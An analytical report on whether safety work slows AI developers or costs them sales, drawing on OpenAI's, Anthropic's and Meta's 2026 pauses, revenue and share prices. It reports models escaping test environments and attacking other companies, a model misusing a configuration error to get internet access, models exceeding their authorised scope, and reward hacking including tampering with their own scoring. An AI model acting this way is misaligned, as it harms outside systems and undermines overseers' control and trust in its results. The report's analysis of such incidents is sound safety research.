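Even if more capable models really do tend to be safer, safety work may still make a given model less capable. In an invented example, a small model scores 50 for ability and 50 for safety, and a large one scores 80 and 75. Safety training raises each model's safety score by 5 points and lowers its ability score by 2. Ability and safety are still strongly correlated across the four versions, even though the training made both models less capable. Before-and-after experiments like those of Huang and Niu and their colleagues can detect such a loss because they compare each model with itself.

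In some tests, models become less safe as they become more capable. Reasoning training made Huang and colleagues' model more capable but also much more likely to answer harmful questions, so its capability gains could not be mistaken for safety gains.

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as work towards goals that are empirically separable from general capability. This would stop companies from relabelling ordinary progress as safety research, but like Dafoe's definition of residual safety, it might exclude safety work that also makes models more capable. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how each safety measure affects both safety and capability scores, including measures that improve both. But Sun and colleagues' formula for the safety tax counts a loss of reasoning ability as a tax and sets any gain to zero, so it can never show a negative tax, even when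 safety training has improved a model's reasoning.

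## What safety work has done to developers' schedules and sales

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training or delayed releases several times for safety reasons. These cases are better evidence of how long safety work delays a developer than comparisons of a model before and after safety training, which don't measure delays. Most of this evidence comes from the companies. They choose which dates to publish and seldom reveal the original planned date, so outsiders often can't work out how long a delay was.

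### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then let projects resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued.

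OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August the company had announced that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI classes this as a Critical capability under its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

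According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. The length of the delay is unknown because the planned release date was never clear. The delay evidently didn't leave OpenAI with a weak product. The company's president, Greg Brockman, calls Astra a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

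The new safeguards also use computing whenever the models run. Detectors check the models as they work and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which need more computing. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If running the model took half of a project's computing and training took the rest, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. This overhead could fall, as it did for Anthropic's customer filters, though OpenAI's investigators have to review whole sequences of actions rather than single conversations.

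Safety checks also inconvenience customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work that defends against hackers. It expected more of these disruptions at launch than it ultimately intended.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

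On 28 September, news came that OpenAI had also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

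### Anthropic's pauses and its weaker pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

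The change makes sense only if a developer falls behind by pausing. Its reasoning also resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. But Anthropic went on to pause or delay its work several times in 2026, so it has been willing to do more than its policy suggests.

Several of these interruptions involved reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which developers train models. Models sometimes find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic saw signs of it in the model Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the environments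 and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and brought them back only after repairing them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

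On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests in an outside partner's environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

In an October post on X, Amodei reported the longest delay. He wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of the company.

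On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller research projects would continue, and that Anthropic had put off the general release of some advanced models until it could better detect misuse.

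WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei told readers American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase almost half of a three-month lead.

Tech Trenches makes the fair objection that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. It also points out that the company kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Those releases are weak evidence about the latest delay, because a late start to pretraining would affect products only months later.

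Anthropic's research also sped up despite its earlier pauses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI itself. The pauses might still have slowed the research, but the estimate shows that any slowdown was small compared with the acceleration from other causes.

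### Delays at Meta and by government order

Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a "misconfiguration" by the firm running the test. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. He was implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, which gave him a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can be careful without one.

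Governments can also delay a model. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls. Attributing all of Anthropic's delays to its own safety work would overstate how much delay that work caused.

### Whether safety work or its absence caused the delays

A pause after an accident can support either side of the argument over whether safety work slows developers down. OpenAI lost two weeks of training to safety work, which suggests that it does. But OpenAI did that work after an attack that better precautions might have prevented, so the delay may also have come from neglecting safety.

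OpenAI's account supports the explanation that neglect caused its summer pause. It tested its existing product safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It also wrote that it had been monitoring some of its research, but not every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. OpenAI had an interest in reassuring customers that its products were safe, but admitting to gaps in its research systems reflected poorly on it.

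Developers turn off some product safeguards during hacking tests because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. OpenAI could have isolated the test environment better and monitored it without spoiling the test, though this would also have taken time.

Suppose those precautions would have taken five days. Since the pause lasted 14 days, they would have saved time on average if the chance of such an accident without them was more than 5/14, or about 36%. The five days are invented, and settling the matter would require the real figure. The calculation should also include the permanent 20% overhead for monitoring.

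| Delay | Would earlier safety work have avoided it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Probably | Existing safeguards would have stopped the attack, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's largest run, held until 28 August | Partly | The attack exposed gaps, but OpenAI also raised its standards for more capable models |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | Partly | A configuration error started it, but OpenAI also had to fix unknown flaws in outside software |
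| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Better training might have kept the model within its authorised scope, if OpenAI knew how to do it |
| Anthropic's April freeze | Mostly | Unchecked environments and untidy code had piled up |
| Mythos, February to June | No sign of it | Anthropic held back a finished or nearly finished model |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Unclear | No accident prompted it, but the company could have moved staff to security sooner |

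Several of these delays may have happened because nobody knew how to do better, rather than through neglect. After investigating its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release. If the necessary methods don't exist, a developer has to invent them before it can proceed safely, and that takes time however diligent it has been.

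These delays happened only because OpenAI decided to stop training that could have continued. A rival with lower standards could have had the same accident, fixed the one fault and lost a day or two. Neglecting safety therefore reliably slows a developer only if the developer, its customers or a government insists on a pause afterwards.

Some neglect of safety harms products directly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Few customers would want a coding assistant that behaves this way, and a model that learns to cheat may also learn less about the task. Anthropic didn't report how much the faulty environments had weakened its ordinary models, so the April freeze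 might have slowed the company for a month but later saved it some or all of that time.

The February rollback is a better example of safety work saving time. Anthropic caught the cheating early and lost three days. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it didn't detect the tendency to cheat until late in training, when rolling back would have meant discarding far more work.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

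- **Planned dates.** Outside evaluators working inside the companies could record each schedule before a delay and note what the researchers did instead.
- **The next models.** If neglect caused the delays, models trained with the new safeguards should need fewer pauses. If each new model needs another long pause even though the company has kept up its precautions, safety work is itself slow.
- **Similar accidents elsewhere.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Comparing their precautions, their pauses and the dates of their next models would show whether the careful companies lost more time in total.

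So far, only OpenAI's September pause gives a hint about the next models. It came after OpenAI had spent the summer tightening its research environments, so that first round of tightening wasn't enough. The September pause was three days shorter than the summer one, but the two covered different work, and the difference could easily be chance.

### Whether safety sells

Anthropic is the obvious case for studying whether customers reward safety work, because it presents itself as the careful developer and published its finances before it listed its shares in November 2026.

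Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. If both figures count revenue in the same way, Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. It therefore rose to about two and a half times its previous level in the quarter when the company froze its training environments and took 150 engineers off its products.

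The timing is only weak evidence that safety work increases sales. Customers in the second quarter were mostly paying for models that Anthropic had built earlier, and most of them couldn't see the work on training environments. Demand for AI was also growing quickly, so Anthropic might have grown just as fast, or faster, if its engineers had worked on new features instead.

Growth then slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. He writes that people disliked three versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and mentions problems with how Fable retains customers' data. The government's suspension of Fable and Mythos may also have reduced sales. By his account, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the same quarter that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so customers' views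 of the attack didn't outweigh the appeal of a strong model.

Asking customers why they chose a company would be better than looking at its revenue, but their answers would still be hard to interpret. A bank that says it chose a supplier for "safety" may mean that the supplier keeps its data confidential, that the model seldom makes things up, or that it won't embarrass the bank in front of clients. The bank may not care whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon. Amodei says customers, like Anthropic's recruits, sometimes push other companies to copy Anthropic's practices. He doesn't say which practices influenced customers, and he would naturally remember the cases that support his strategy.

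In its prospectus, a document companies must file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. The warnings suggest that Anthropic's advisers found both effects believable, but they are not forecasts. Lawyers put every plausible risk into a prospectus because investors can sue over what it leaves out.

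The market's reaction to the six-week delay seems to be stronger evidence. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher. If investors had thought the delay would badly damage the company, the price should have fallen.

Other things could have moved the share price that day, though. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed and some experts doubted. The delay wasn't entirely new to investors, since Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus in October that it was putting off pretraining for more than a month. In his essay, Amodei asked for laws that would slow his rivals too, which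 investors might have welcomed for reasons unrelated to safety.

The method researchers used for airline crashes would remove the effect of a general rise in share prices on 30 November, but not the effects of the index funds' purchases or the rumours.

A company could measure how safeguards affect sales by giving similar customers the same model with different safeguards and comparing how much they use it. OpenAI could do roughly this with Astra, because it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and gives some security specialists fuller access. But those groups differ in many other ways, so a difference in use might not be due to the safeguards. Even a comparison of similar customers would show only how much the safeguards they notice put them off, and not how much the company gains from a reputation for being careful with everyone. Customers can also like a model more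 for being less safe, as with the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### What developers and researchers say

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that discussing safety and capabilities separately was a "false dichotomy", because the two were related in many ways and its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that safety needed to progress faster relative to capabilities. OpenAI was building some of the world's most capable models at the time, so it had a lot to gain from the idea that building them also helped safety.

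Its reports of "great cost and delays" three years later are compatible with the 2023 statement, which is about what safety researchers learn from capable models. Researchers may need powerful models to study alignment, and a company may also lose weeks of training while it secures those models. The 2023 statement doesn't rule out that one more precaution would delay the next release.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry agreed on shared safety standards. His view counts for more than most because it implies slowing his own company's research, although shared standards would reduce the disadvantage to OpenAI.

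Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, proposes an industry-wide slowdown. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, then adds common limits for companies in democratic countries, and ends with an agreement that includes China. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can teach them much more, so he thinks an extra year or two could now be very useful.

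Amodei would benefit from rules that slowed every company, because Anthropic could then be careful without falling behind. Describing its delays as sacrifices also helps Anthropic's reputation, but shareholders would prefer to hear that the delays do little harm to the business. Mowshowitz noticed the difference and thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing despite short-term harm to itself, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

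Employees have also asked for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who own shares could lose money if progress slowed, which makes their calls more credible. But anyone who calls for coordination is assuming that a company would lose by slowing down alone, and Gao and his colleagues may have taken that assumption from the race argument itself.

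Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey disagreed that alignment and capability work were mutually exclusive, which seems to contradict the assumption that safety must come at the expense of speed. The result suited AE Studio, which wants more funding for alignment research. The statement was also easy to disagree with, since a single project that improved both would make it false. Some researchers probably disagreed because they hoped that safety work would make up for the time and money it took. Others may have disagreed because they worried that it would speed up capabilities, as Christiano's critics did when they complained that work on RLHF had sped up the race. A more useful survey would ask researchers how many weeks each of their company's precautions had added to the schedule for its last release, and how many it had saved.
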